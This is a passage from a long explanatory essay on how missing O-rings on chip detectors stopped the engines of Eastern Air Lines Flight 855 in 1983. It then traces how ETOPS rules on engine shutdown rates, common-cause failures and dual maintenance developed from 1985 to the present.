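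But the chance of three separate mistakes was the right comparison only if no single cause could drain the oil from all three engines. The crew looked for a single cause in the instruments. The flight engineer radioed Eastern's maintenance staff in Miami to ask whether one electrical fault could affect all the gauges. They replied that the three oil quantity gauges shared a power supply, the No. 2 AC bus. He checked its circuit breaker and found nothing wrong. Nobody in the cockpit had in mind a single cause that could affect all three engines, such as a job that mechanics had done on them the night before.

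The NTSB judged that most pilots would have reasoned the same way. No L-1011 had ever lost the oil from all three engines, while faulty gauges were fairly common. The crew also did not know about the twelve earlier incidents. Engine 3 stopped five or six minutes after they saw the zero readings, just as they had established that the instruments were working.

Engine 2 had lost its oil pressure about eight minutes before the other gauges reached zero, which counted against the theory. If its leak was real and the other readings were false, the aircraft had suffered two unrelated failures within eight minutes. If engine 2's readings were false too, the electrical fault must have started with one engine's instruments and then spread. A fault common to the engines would have needed only one cause. A crew with no idea what such a fault might be could hardly give this much weight, but it would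 have been a useful hint to someone who had heard about the chip detectors.

The NTSB was more critical of the flight engineer's attention to the gauges. By his own account, he did not look at them for about five minutes before the first light came on, while he prepared the landing data for Nassau. He then missed another four or five minutes of readings while he worked through the checklists for shutting down engine 2. The gauges were at eye level in front of his seat. If he had watched them, he might have seen the oil in engines 1 and 3 fall over several minutes, which would have been hard to explain as a sudden loss of electrical power.

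It is not clear how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped, because the aircraft was already committed to Miami. The crew could have shut down engine 3 when its light came on, but as the NTSB pointed out, engine 1 would still have shown no oil. They would have been flying on one engine that might stop at any moment. But an early shutdown might have kept engine 3 in good enough condition to restart, as it did for engine 2.

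### How lack of oil stopped the engines

Engines 1 and 3 stopped because their fuel pumps stopped, although the aircraft had left Miami with 46,000 pounds (about 21 tonnes) of fuel. Each engine drives its own fuel pump. A gear on the engine's high-pressure shaft turns a second gear, which drives the pump through a gearbox on the outside of the engine. The two gears mesh only if the high-pressure location bearing keeps the shaft from sliding forwards or backwards.

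Without oil, the steel balls in that bearing overheated until they were close to melting. The bearing could no longer hold the shaft in place, and the high-pressure compressor moved backwards. The bearing that held the second gear also overheated, so that gear moved outwards. The teeth of the two gears smeared against each other and then lost contact. With nothing turning the fuel pump, fuel stopped flowing and the flame went out.

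Investigators found the high-pressure bearings in engines 1 and 3 locked solid. The bearings had locked after the engines stopped, when the softened metal cooled and hardened. In engine 3, a second main bearing had also badly overheated, and some of its balls were worn flat. The same bearing in engine 1 was dry and discoloured, but its balls were still round.

### Why engine 2 started again

Engine 2 had less oil left than either of the engines that had failed. After the landing, investigators drained the oil tank and external gearbox of each engine:

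| Engine | Oil left in tank and gearbox | Running after the low-pressure light | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 quarts | At least 10 minutes, until it failed | High-pressure shaft locked |
| 2 | 3 quarts | Crew shut it down promptly; it ran about 8 minutes after the restart | Minor heat damage |
| 3 | 5 quarts | At least 5 minutes, until it failed | Two of its three shafts locked |

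How long each engine had run without enough oil mattered more than how much oil it had left, because friction heats a dry bearing only while the shaft is turning under load. The captain had ordered engine 2 shut down at the first warning, before its main bearings got hot enough to lose their shape, and the gears that drove its fuel pump still meshed properly. The crew restarted it 23 minutes later. They had kept the other two engines running with low oil pressure because they needed the thrust and did not believe the gauges, and by the end the gears in those engines were too damaged for more oil to help.

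The restart was still a narrow escape. Two attempts to restart engine 2 had failed at higher altitudes, as had attempts to restart engines 3 and 1. Investigators found discoloured balls in engine 2's gear drive and light wear on its high-pressure bearing, which showed that its bearings had begun to overheat, either before its shutdown or during its last eight minutes of running. The NTSB concluded from the small amount of oil left that engine 2 was close to stopping when the aircraft landed. After mechanics serviced it, however, it ran normally up to take-off power, with vibration within limits.

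The captain shut down engine 2 when its warning light came on, the ordinary way to protect a faulty engine while the other two, which he believed were sound, flew the aircraft home. The shutdown also kept engine 2 usable, which he did not know at the time, because it was the only engine that stopped before its bearings failed.

### Probable cause

In its report, adopted on 9 March 1984, the NTSB gave the missing O-rings as the probable cause. It blamed Eastern's mechanics for not following the procedure, their supervisors for repeatedly failing to make them follow it, and the airline's management for failing to recognise the significance of the earlier incidents or act effectively on them. It named the FAA's maintenance inspectors as contributors because they had also failed to assess those incidents properly or take effective measures against them.

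The NTSB criticized the general foreman of the night shift more than any other supervisor. He had written a memorandum about the detector problem two months before the accident, yet he did nothing about his mechanics' habit of not fitting new rings. When asked how the rings got onto the detectors, he said only "that is the way they come from supply". Detectors from the cabinet in his own office did come with rings, but those from the stock room did not.

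In the NTSB's view, management could also have changed the card to match what the mechanics were doing. If Eastern had decided that detectors should arrive with their rings on, it would have had to assign someone to fit them and apply the same rule to the stock room.

Carbone argues that the root cause was the culture of the Miami maintenance base, where mechanics had become complacent about a job they did constantly. He also criticises the investigators for not finding out whether other Eastern stations had the same habits. His argument about culture has some support, since the two mechanics were doing what was normal on their shift. But mechanics in Atlanta and New York had also left off the seals, so a problem confined to Miami could not be the whole explanation. Flight Safety Foundation's *From the Top* instead treats the accident as a lesson for senior management.

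The probable cause finding covers who failed to do what, but it leaves out two facts that explain why this mistake stopped three engines when earlier ones had stopped no more than one. Eastern did the same job on all three engines in one night, and the detectors came from an unusual source.

### Eastern's new card

On 17 May 1983, twelve days after the flight, Eastern issued a revised version of card 7204. Detectors now came without rings, and each package had two rings attached in a separate packet. Mechanics had to motor each engine for at least 30 seconds and no more than two minutes. The lower limit was ten seconds longer than it had taken to reveal a leak in Eastern's tests. The upper limit probably protected the starter, which Carbone says can suffer damage after about two minutes.

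Once the rings came in separate packets, the mechanic had to fit them every time, as the card required. If he forgot, he would have two rings left over. A package with no rings attached would also look wrong, whereas the bare detectors of 5 May had looked much like any others inside their packaging.

Communication at the airline was still poor. On 16 May, the day before the new card took effect, the night general foreman who would have to implement it told investigators that he did not know of any new procedures. The Miami maintenance manager said he was surprised to hear this.

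FAA inspectors also watched how Eastern issued and carried out work cards, varied their hours to cover all the shifts, and removed detectors that did not match the new packaging from the supply rooms. In June 1983 the FAA began a 60-day programme of extra checks on airlines in its Southern Region. An intensive audit of Eastern in July produced eleven maintenance findings, which the airline had corrected by 26 August.

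Eastern reported no further engine shutdowns from detector faults after it introduced these measures, which the NTSB took as proof that the problem could have been solved earlier. The evidence is good but not conclusive. Eastern had eight such shutdowns in the twenty months before Flight 855. If the later record covers the ten months up to the report's adoption, about four more would have been expected at the old rate, and the chance of seeing none was about one in fifty. The improvement was probably real, but Eastern's mechanics had just seen three engines fail because of missing rings, and they may have been more careful for a while regardless of the card's instructions. It is also unclear from the record how much of the improvement came from the new packaging and how much from the longer leak check.

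### The Board's recommendations

In its letter of 29 March 1984, the NTSB made six recommendations to the FAA. The first was to give FAA inspectors data on failure trends, drawn from the airlines' own reports and ranked by importance for safety. The second was to require principal maintenance inspectors to report periodically on whether the fixes they had ordered were working. This was a direct response to what had happened after the inspector had Eastern's card changed.

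The other four dealt with preparing an aircraft to land on water. Flight 855 did not have to ditch, but its passengers and cabin crew had prepared for it. The flight engineer announced that "ditching is imminent" while the aircraft was still above 10,000 feet, and the passengers stayed bent forward in the brace position for about ten minutes. Time's *A 30¢ nightmare* attributes the announcement to the captain, but the NTSB names the flight engineer. The senior flight attendant did not know what was wrong or how long she had, and when she went to the cockpit to ask, the busy flight engineer waved her out.

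Of the 92 passengers who answered the NTSB's questionnaire, 63 had some difficulty putting on their life vests. Some could not find the vests or open the packages, and a common problem was pulling down the back panel with a seat belt fastened. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Eastern's cockpit checklists agree with its cabin manual, so that pilots would tell flight attendants the nature of an emergency and the time available, and give a standard signal for the brace position. It also asked for similar checks at other airlines, research into vests that passengers could put on quickly with their belts fastened, and a twelve-month deadline for fitting all airline aircraft with vests that met the latest standard.

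None of the six recommendations called for separating the work on different engines by night, mechanic or batch of parts. The longer leak check and the separate packets of rings were Eastern's own measures. Even if an airline followed the recommendations and adopted Eastern's measures, it could still change all three detectors on an L-1011 in one night, with one mechanic and parts from one shelf.

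## The arithmetic that let two-engine airliners cross oceans, 1985 to 2003

In June 1985, two years after Flight 855 lost all three of its engines, the FAA began to let two-engine airliners fly up to two hours from an airport, twice as far as the 60-minute rule allowed. Airlines wanted to fly the new twins between the United States and Europe (FAA, 2007). The case for the two-hour limit, and for the longer ones that followed, depended on how often both engines would fail for unrelated reasons.

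### Two hours from an airport, 1985

The FAA set out the terms in *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), an advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation. Every point on the route had to be within 120 minutes of an adequate airport at cruising speed with one engine stopped, and at least half of the long-range part had to be within 90 minutes of one. An airline with especially reliable engines could also apply to plan for a diversion of up to 138 minutes when weather ruled out closer airports.

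The aircraft and the airline each needed approval. For the aircraft, FAA specialists studied every engine shutdown the type had had worldwide, normally over at least 250,000 engine-hours, and decided whether the manufacturer had dealt with the causes. The airline normally needed twelve months' experience with the same aircraft and engine, and a programme to track its engines' oil use. The FAA also required three independent sources of electrical power, and enough power from the remaining systems to land safely after one engine had stopped. Lynn Helms had refused to relax the 60-minute rule because he worried about power after an engine stopped.

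The FAA then required that the chance of losing both engines to independent causes be no more than 1 in 100 million per hour, and that the chance from independent design faults be no more than a tenth of that. This left most of the allowance for faults in how airlines ran and maintained their engines. Neither limit covered causes shared by both engines. In the same circular, the FAA asked for an "acceptably low" risk of double failure from all design and operational causes, but it gave no figure.

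The circular also set no limit on the in-flight shutdown rate. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA described the early method as "fix all problems". Whenever a new fault appeared in service, its engineers added the remedy to the list of changes the type needed for long flights. Several airlines objected to having to keep upgrading aircraft the FAA had already approved.

### A shutdown rate for each distance, 1988

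In December 1988 the FAA raised the maximum diversion time to 180 minutes and tied each limit to an engine shutdown rate. As the FAA describes the revised circular, an aircraft type needed a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 20,000 hours) for 120 minutes, and 0.02 or less (one in 50,000) for 180. A type that met only the first standard also needed a list of corrective actions that would bring its rate down to 0.02, and it became eligible for 180 minutes after a year of flying under the 120-minute limit. The current regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, still uses both figures and applies them to the world fleet's twelve-month average.

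These rates agree well with the 1985 test. Let E be the chance that an engine shuts down in any one hour, and t the hours needed to reach an airport. By the same reasoning as for the piston twins of 1952, the chance of a first failure in a given hour is 2E and the chance of a second during the diversion is about Et, so the risk of losing both is

2E × Et = 2E²t per hour of flight

With 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a two-hour diversion, the estimated chance of losing both engines is 2 × 0.00005² × 2 per flight hour, which is exactly 1 in 100 million. With 0.02 shutdowns and a three-hour diversion, it is 2.4 in a billion, about a quarter of the 1985 limit. The FAA may have derived the rates another way, and the formula is rough. It overstates the risk by assuming the aircraft is at its maximum distance from an airport for the whole flight, and understates it by ignoring the extra strain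 on the surviving engine.

The new limits worked well. Two-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

### The exposure index of 2003

By the late 1990s airlines wanted to go beyond 180 minutes. In March 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes, but only in the North Pacific, and only when weather or airport conditions prevented a normal 180-minute flight. That June it asked an advisory committee to turn the circulars into regulations and work out how far beyond 180 minutes twins could go. According to the FAA's *Extended Range Operations with two-Engine Aircraft*, which collects the committee's papers, the working group had a year and delivered most of its report in July 2002. More than 50 people from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and other groups took part.

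At the group's early meetings the FAA presented a new way to compare routes, which the group adopted and the FAA published in its 2003 proposal. The agency criticised the existing approach as one-dimensional because it looked only at the longest possible diversion. An engine can fail anywhere on a route, so the average distance to an airport matters more than the maximum. The length of the flight matters too, since a longer flight gives the first engine more time to fail. The new measure, called the ETOPS Exposure Index, is

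L × D × E²

where L is the length of the route, D the average diversion distance, both in nautical miles, and E the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. It follows from the same reasoning as the formula above. The chance of a first shutdown rises with L × E and the chance of a second one during the diversion with D × E, and multiplying the two gives the index. The constants drop out, so the result is useful only for comparing one route or engine with another.

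The FAA used this example:

| Route length (nautical miles) | Average diversion (nautical miles) | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 800 | 0.02 | 1,760 |
| 5,500 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 1,760 |
| 11,000 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 1,760 |

The first row describes a twin at the existing 180-minute standard. Halving the shutdown rate divides E² by four, so the product of the two distances can be four times as large for the same risk. These distances hardly restrict a flight, because an average diversion of 3,200 nautical miles would take eight hours at 400 knots, and no two points on Earth are 11,000 nautical miles apart by the shortest route. The working group therefore regarded a rate of about 0.01 as enough for practically unrestricted flight. Several other risk equations it compared gave the same answer.

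The FAA also made the argument without a formula. At one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, a typical twin would have two shutdowns in its working life, and nobody would reasonably expect two unrelated shutdowns to happen on the same flight. Engines in service were already shutting down less often than that.

The index is a relative measure, and nothing in the model shows that 1,760 is safe. The FAA took the existing risk as its starting point because the record of long flights on two engines was excellent. It still thought it prudent for two-engine airliners to stay within 180 minutes of an airport whenever possible, partly because illness or a failure elsewhere on the aircraft can also force a diversion.

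The working group also applied the method to larger aircraft, counting the loss of three engines as catastrophic for both three-engine and four-engine types. A three-engine aircraft with a shutdown rate of about 0.2, or a four-engine aircraft with a rate of about 0.1, had the same independent risk as a twin with a rate of 0.01. The four-engine aircraft needs a lower rate than the three-engine one because, after two failures, either of its two remaining engines could be the third to fail. In 1982, the L-1011s of the three airlines that the NTSB compared with Eastern met this standard, with rates between 0.08 and 0.20, while Eastern's fell somewhat short at 0.27. But those figures exclude shutdowns caused by chip detectors, and even with them included, the calculation would have given no warning of Flight 855.

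### One per cent of shutdowns

The FAA said its model was for independent failures. It said the biggest threat to long-range safety, on aircraft with any number of engines, was the loss of several engines to a common cause, a cascading failure or a lack of fuel. Its first example of a common cause was the installation of the chip detectors on Eastern's L-1011.

Suppose each engine on a twin-engine airliner shuts down 0.01 times per 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is always three hours from an airport during a ten-hour flight. In a billion such flights, an engine would shut down on about 200,000. The chance of the other engine failing independently within the next three hours is 0.00003, so the aircraft would lose both engines on about six flights. This estimate omits failures with a common cause, such as the same maintenance error on both engines.

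Now assume that on 1% of those 200,000 flights, whatever stopped the first engine is also present in the second and stops it before the aircraft can land. That adds 2,000 double failures, or two in a million flights, more than 300 times the independent figure. (The 1% here is a share of the flights on which an engine shuts down. The common-cause fraction β counts each engine's failures separately, so a β of 0.01 would give half as many double failures.)

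The same calculation for better and worse engines, again for a billion flights, gives:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Both engines lost independently | Both lost to a shared cause, if 1% of shutdowns have one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | 10,000 | 67 |
| 0.02 | 24 | 4,000 | 167 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 2,000 | 333 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 200 | 3,333 |

At the 1988 standard for two-hour diversions, shared causes were already a larger risk than independent double failures. By 2003, engine improvements had made the risk of independent double failures almost negligible by comparison.

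The trade publication Defense Daily made a similar objection to the working group's report before the FAA published its proposal. It quoted an estimate by Pierre Sprey, whom it described as a statistical expert, for engines at the 0.02 rate and a three-hour diversion. He put the chance of an independent double failure at 1.9 in 100 million. The article gives this figure per hour of engine operation, but it fits the chance over an eight-hour flight. According to the article, the figure would be 3.2 in 100,000, or 1,668 times higher, if one shutdown in 1,000 had a shared cause.

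The second number appears to be wrong. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that either engine shuts down is 3.2 in 10,000, and a thousandth of that is 3.2 in 10 million. The published figure matches a share of one in ten. With a share of one in 1,000, the total risk would be about 18 times the figure for independent failures, so the objection still holds but is much weaker.

### Looking for a measured share

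The 1% is an assumption, and so is Sprey's one in 1,000. The FAA's account of its model lists several double failures but no measured share, and the relevant records allow only rough estimates.

Eastern's monthly L-1011 figures for September 1981 to April 1983 contain 207 shutdowns, and Flight 855 followed in May. Counting that flight as one more occasion gives a share of 1 in 208, or about 0.5%. Many of the shutdowns followed false vibration alarms, and excluding those would bring the share nearer 1%. But the estimate rests on a single event, and Eastern's records are used here only because that event happened, so the true share for airliners in general is probably lower.

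Defense Daily put the traffic at about 1,000 ETOPS flights a day by twin-engine airliners, with an engine shutdown roughly once a week at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. If every flight lasted eight hours and was always three hours from an airport, independent failures would stop both engines about once in 570 years. If 1% of shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, a double failure would happen about once in 20 months.

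In 2001, two twin-engine airliners lost power in both engines within five months of each other. A United Airlines Boeing 767 flying from Hawaii to California lost power briefly during the climb, and the crew restarted the engines and turned back. An Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines to fuel starvation and glided more than 100 miles to the Azores. Two such events in one year are hard to reconcile with engines failing independently. They do not establish the 1% either, because the article presumably mentions 2001 as a bad year, and the Air Transat engines stopped for lack of fuel rather than from faults in both engines.

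The conclusion does not depend on the exact share of shutdowns that come from shared causes. On a three-hour diversion at the 0.01 rate, shared causes become the larger risk once they account for more than about one shutdown in 33,000. A fleet with one shutdown a week would take more than 600 years to reach 33,000 shutdowns. Airlines could therefore operate for decades without seeing a shared cause, even if shared causes were the more likely way to lose both engines.

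### What a fleet average leaves out

The shutdown rate is also poor at detecting shared causes. Suppose a type flies two million engine-hours in a year and has 20 shutdowns, a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. If one aircraft then loses both engines, the rate rises to 0.011, still well inside the 0.02 limit. Two more single shutdowns on different aircraft would have raised it by the same amount. The FAA recognised part of this problem, and noted in its proposal that one event might call for action even when an airline's rate was acceptable.

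Another weakness is that the rate counts only engines that stop. Defense Daily pointed out that a crew that sees a warning may reduce an engine to idle and finish the flight, which keeps the event out of the statistics. It suggested tracking a second rate that included engines at idle.

The limit on diversion time is not much better suited to the problem. It shortens the time the second engine has to survive, which helps a great deal if that engine is sound. On Flight 855, the other two engines stopped 13 and 18 minutes after the first low-pressure warning, so even the old 60-minute limit would have allowed a flight too far from any airport to reach one in time. The working group's report, as quoted by Defense Daily, suggested that failures from bad servicing, such as a leak from a badly assembled oil tube, tend to appear early in a flight, when the aircraft is still near its departure airport.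 But Defense Daily also cited a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that lost oil from both engines in December 1999, hours after take-off.

The FAA therefore had to deal with shared causes by other means, which it listed in its 2003 proposal. The first was that no single person should service more than one engine at the same time, a protection that improving the engines could not have provided. Engine makers would also test for heavy rain and hail, and airlines would carry generous fuel reserves and monitor the condition of their engines.

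## The ETOPS limit on dual maintenance, 1988 to today

The American rule bars an airline from doing the same job on both engines in one visit, even with a separate technician for each, unless it cannot avoid doing so. In that case, each engine must have its own technician, or one technician may do both under the direct supervision of a second qualified person. People often summarise the rule as a ban on one technician working on both engines, and the FAA's 2003 list put it in nearly those words, but the main restriction is on the work itself.

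### From guidance to regulation

The FAA calls this dual maintenance, meaning the same work on two or more similar redundant units in one maintenance visit. The limit began in its advisory circulars. The FAA's 2003 proposal describes its maintenance rules as codifying 18 years of guidance from the 1985 and 1988 circulars. The advisory committee's draft had one item on preventing dual maintenance and another on procedures for when an airline could not avoid it, and the FAA kept both. By the proposal's account, an airline seeking approval for three-hour diversions under the 1988 circular already had to plan its maintenance to comply with the limit, or persuade the FAA that another method met the same standard.

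In explaining the limit, the FAA described a single mechanic repeating an error on several systems, such as failing to install O-rings on oil or fuel parts of more than one engine. O-rings were also missing on Flight 855, but two mechanics had left them off. The FAA added that using two or more mechanics reduces the risk, but it gave no figure. Its main instruction was that airlines should never schedule routine tasks on several similar units, such as oil and fuel filter changes, for the same visit.

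FedEx, KLM and the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, argued that the limit was unnecessary because manufacturers' maintenance planning documents already covered it. The FAA replied in the 2007 rule that the critical systems in those documents did not necessarily include every system that mattered on a long flight. FedEx also pointed out that airlines already had to inspect certain jobs, and thought these inspections would catch repeated errors. The FAA accepted such an inspection as one way to check the work, but said it might not be sufficient.

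In the same reply, the FAA called repeated maintenance mistakes the greatest threat to the safety of long flights by these aircraft. It had recorded ten multiple-engine failures from maintenance errors since 1982, or about one every two and a half years. It did not give the number of flights or say how many of the ten involved the same mistake on each engine, so the count is good evidence that the problem recurred but does not give a rate per flight.

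The proposal would have covered aircraft with any number of engines. Airbus, Singapore Airlines and the British regulator were among those who objected to including aircraft with three or four engines, and some critics pointed to 30 to 50 years of successful long flights. The FAA believed that all operators would benefit from an ETOPS maintenance programme, but it exempted aircraft with more than two engines because it could not justify the cost, given the number and reliability of their engines. However, extra engines do little to protect against a mistake that mechanics repeat on all of them, which was the danger the limit was meant to address.

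### The mistaken text of January 2007

The Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, had joined United, Continental and others in asking for changes to the proposed limit, and the FAA rewrote it. The new text, published on 16 January 2007, was too broad. It barred an airline from working on more than one ETOPS Significant System in the same visit if bad work could make such a system fail (Federal Register, 2007). These are systems whose failure could endanger an ETOPS flight and which the airline lists in its ETOPS maintenance document. Under this rule, mechanics who replaced a generator on one engine could not also have repaired an air-conditioning unit in the same visit.

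The exception applied only in an "unforeseen circumstance", so it did not cover scheduled work. Taken literally, the text would have ruled out doing a heavy check in a single visit, because mechanics work on most of the aircraft's systems during such a check.

The FAA corrected the text on 15 February 2007, the day the rule took effect, so the January version never applied to the large airlines. The FAA made the same change for commuter and on-demand operators on 10 May.

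The FAA said the correction was not substantive because the agency had only ever meant to restate its guidance, but the change made a large difference to airlines. The limit now applies to work on "the same or a substantially similar" system, while the January version covered work on any two systems. An airline may also now use the exception whenever it cannot avoid dual maintenance, whether or not it foresaw the problem. The narrower limit probably reduces safety only slightly, because two unrelated jobs seldom go wrong in the same way.

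### Section 121.374(c), clause by clause

The limit is in paragraph (c) of section 121.374 of the federal aviation regulations, *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. The FAA amended the section again in 2008 and 2018, but in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations last checked for updates in February 2026, paragraph (c) has the same wording as in February 2007.

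| Clause | What it means for the airline |
|---|---|
| (c)(1) | It may not do dual maintenance, scheduled or unscheduled, on the same or a substantially similar ETOPS Significant System in one visit, if bad work could make such a system fail |
| (c)(2) | If it cannot avoid dual maintenance, it may go ahead on the conditions below |
| (c)(2)(i) | A different technician works on each affected system, **or** |
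| (c)(2)(ii) | The same technician works on each of them under the direct supervision of a second qualified person; **and** |
| (c)(2)(iii) | In either case, a qualified person carries out a ground test, plus any in-flight test that the airline's verification programme requires |

Airlines can use either staffing option, but they must do the ground test in both cases. In 2007 the FAA wrote that it did not intend to require a certain number of mechanics per aircraft, but expected airlines to have procedures that prevent the same mistake on two systems.

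The paragraph is less clear about what dual maintenance is. The exception refers to dual maintenance "as defined in paragraph (c)(1)", but (c)(1) uses the term without defining it. The FAA explains it in *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), which replaced the 1988 circular and which the FAA still lists as active. Work on the "same" system means action on the same part of two identical but separate systems, such as replacing both engines' chip detectors. Work on "substantially similar" systems means work on engine-driven components of both engines, such as the generator on engine 1 and a pump on engine 2. The FAA presumably grouped these different parts because each attaches to its engine and could disable it if a mechanic fitted it badly.

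The circular mistakenly puts "and" between two of its conditions, separate technicians and one supervised technician, so an airline that followed it literally would have to meet contradictory requirements on the same job. The regulation, which is binding, uses "or".

The limit does not apply to topping up fluids, which the FAA does not count as maintenance, so one person may legally refill the oil in both engines on the same night. Yet the agency reported in the circular that bad servicing had caused engine shutdowns and diversions at some ETOPS airlines. It encourages airlines to use a different person for each engine but accepts that many cannot, because of their routes or staffing.

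The FAA addressed one version of this error, an oil cap fitted badly or left off, through engine design. It knew of several cases in which one or both engines had lost oil this way. It proposed that engines for ETOPS aircraft have tanks that would not lose a hazardous amount of oil after such an error, and it ruled out maintenance procedures as a way to comply. Such tanks protect both engines even if a mechanic makes the same mistake on each. The final rule let existing twin-engine types continue flying up to 180 minutes from an airport without the new tanks, so the older fleet still depends on mechanics fitting the cap correctly.

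### A schedule that keeps the engines apart

An airline mostly complies through planning. The FAA expects it to package routine work so that dual maintenance never falls on one visit. As an invented example, take a twin that flies 100 hours a week and has one long night stop a week. Mechanics must check each engine's chip detector at least every 500 hours and change its oil and fuel filters at least every 1,000. The planners aim for 400 and 800 hours to leave some slack:

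| Week | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip detector, oil filter | No work |
| 3 | No work | Chip detector, oil filter |
| 5 | Chip detector, fuel filter | No work |
| 7 | No work | Chip detector, fuel filter |
| 9 | Chip detector, oil filter (cycle repeats) | No work |

Staggering the checks doesn't change the number of jobs, but mechanics open an engine on twice as many nights. Both engines on a new aircraft are due for their first check at the same time, so the airline does one engine's check 200 hours early, which keeps the later checks staggered.

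Suppose a mechanic fits a detector without O-rings to engine 1 in week 1. The engine loses its oil on the next flight, and the crew shuts it down and lands on engine 2, which still has its old detector. Mechanics then have two weeks to find the cause before anyone opens engine 2. Staggering the work gives this protection even if every spare detector on the shelf lacks its O-rings.

Servicing the engines 200 hours apart keeps the same fault out of both only if it appears in engine 1 before engine 2 is serviced. If the fault took 300 hours to stop an engine, engine 2 would already have it when engine 1 failed. The crew might still have time to land, since engine 2 would be 200 hours behind, but only if both faults developed at about the same speed.

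Unplanned work can disrupt the schedule. In a case described in the 2003 proposal, a pilot reports a fault on one engine when the other is due for routine maintenance. If this happens in week 5 of the example, the airline can repair engine 2 and use the 100 hours of slack to postpone work on engine 1's detector and filter for a week. If it had planned every check at the legal limit, it would have to use the exception.

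The FAA gives examples of dual maintenance that is hard to postpone, such as when an aircraft lands with oil-system faults on both engines. It also accepts that airlines cannot always stagger the work in a heavy check, and asks them to minimize dual maintenance there. Heavy checks are planned months ahead, so the exception covers much foreseeable work as well as emergencies.

### European and international guidance

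Other regulators, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, have similar limits. AviationHunt's *EDTO Maintenance Dispatch & Continued Airworthiness*, a trade guide, says that the American rule and the European guidance, AMC 20-6, both "legally bar" simultaneous work on identical systems. That is too strong, because AMC 20-6 is an "acceptable means of compliance", which is closer to an FAA circular than to a regulation, and both sets of provisions allow for cases in which an airline cannot separate the work. Europe also has a separate rule on repeated errors that covers all aircraft, whatever their routes.

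The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, now uses the term "extended diversion time operations" for such flights. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Standards Document Extended Diversion Time Operations EDTO 1* (2025) says ICAO's standards took more than ten years to develop and are based on the lessons of ETOPS. An ICAO maintenance course lists "Multiple Similar Systems" as one element of an approved programme. It tells airlines to include the requirements of section 121.374 "or equivalent", and names AMC 20-6 as another source of them. An airline outside the United States may therefore face much the same limit, although its own regulator decides the wording and how strictly to apply it.

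### Flight 855 under the rule

The American rule would not have applied to Flight 855, a three-engine aircraft on a short trip. Even if the FAA had kept its plan to include aircraft with more than two engines, the route would have been too short to count as ETOPS. Today, the rule also does not apply to an airline that uses its twin-engine aircraft only on short flights.

But suppose Eastern had been under the rule and had applied it to all three engines. Changing three chip detectors in one night would clearly have been dual maintenance. If mechanics had changed the detector on one engine that night, only that engine would have lost its oil. The crew would have landed on the other two, and the flight would probably have become the thirteenth single-engine entry in Eastern's list of oil losses. Even if Eastern had blamed the mechanic, as it had before, never learned why the rings were missing,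 and fitted another detector without rings to the next engine on the next visit, it would not have put all three engines at risk together.

The clause requiring separate maintenance on each engine would have done most to prevent the accident, but the short inspection interval would have made it the hardest for Eastern to follow. Checking one engine at each overnight stop would have left about 66 flight-hours between checks of each engine, less than Eastern's old interval of 90 but far more than the 25 that Rolls-Royce recommended. The alternative was to do some checks in the daytime, between flights. Eastern could plausibly have argued that it could not avoid dual maintenance and used the exception every night.

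Under the exception, Eastern could have assigned a different technician to each engine, using three technicians instead of two. All three could still have drawn a tagged package from the same stock room, assumed that the rings were on the detector, and installed it by feel without them. Eastern would then have met the technician clause and still lost the oil from every engine.

Supervision might have been no better. The night general foreman, an obvious choice of supervisor, believed that detectors came from supply with their rings on. He might have noticed a mechanic handling the part carelessly or skipping a step on the card. But he would have had to check for the rings himself, and he had no more reason than the mechanics to doubt they were there.

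The remaining safeguard is the ground test. Eastern's ten seconds of motoring was too short to show a leak, but the 30-second test it adopted after the accident would very probably have exposed all three leaks, no matter who had fitted the detectors or where they came from. In its 2008 circular, the FAA refers airlines to the maintenance manuals for the content of these tests and notes that they often include leak checks after a ground run. Running the engine should push oil to the detector more reliably than turning it briefly on the starter. But an airline whose manual set no minimum time could do a ten-second test and believe it had complied.

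The rule lets an airline do the in-flight test on a flight with passengers, provided that it finishes by the ETOPS entry point, where the long-range part of the route begins. For a twin, that point is normally an hour's flying from an adequate airport. On Flight 855, the second and third engines to fail stopped 32 and 37 minutes after take-off, so on a long ocean flight from Miami the aircraft would have lost all power before it reached the entry point. The crew could have turned back in time only if they had known that both or all of the engines had just had the same work, and had watched the oil closely from the start.

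Other parts of section 121.374 would have helped less than one might expect:

- Before each ETOPS flight, a qualified person must check the oil level and how fast the engine is using oil. On 5 May the tanks were full before departure, because the leak started only when the engines turned.
- The airline must control its parts so that mechanics can identify them properly. The detectors in the Miami stock room were the right parts with the right tags, and what they lacked was a pair of seals.
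- The airline must report each in-flight shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, investigate it and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. Eastern already reported its detector incidents weekly, and the FAA's inspector had accepted discipline and retraining as the remedy.

One provision might have helped Eastern before Flight 855. If an airline's shutdown rate over twelve months exceeds a limit, it must review its whole operation for "common cause effects and systemic errors" and report to the FAA within 30 days. The most lenient limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Eastern's rate for 1982 was 0.27, even excluding shutdowns for false vibration alarms and detector faults, so it would have had to send the FAA such a review well before the flight. Eastern's engineers were mainly worried about vibration and might have written the review about that. But someone looking for causes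 common to several engines would have had a reason to ask where the detectors came from.

### How much a second person adds

There is little evidence on second-person checks in this setting. The FAA gave no data for its statement that two or more mechanics reduce the risk. The second mechanic on Flight 855 added nothing, but a single case cannot show how often a second mechanic helps. He would have helped against one person's mistake, such as when a mechanic is tired or misremembers a step and repeats the error on the next engine.

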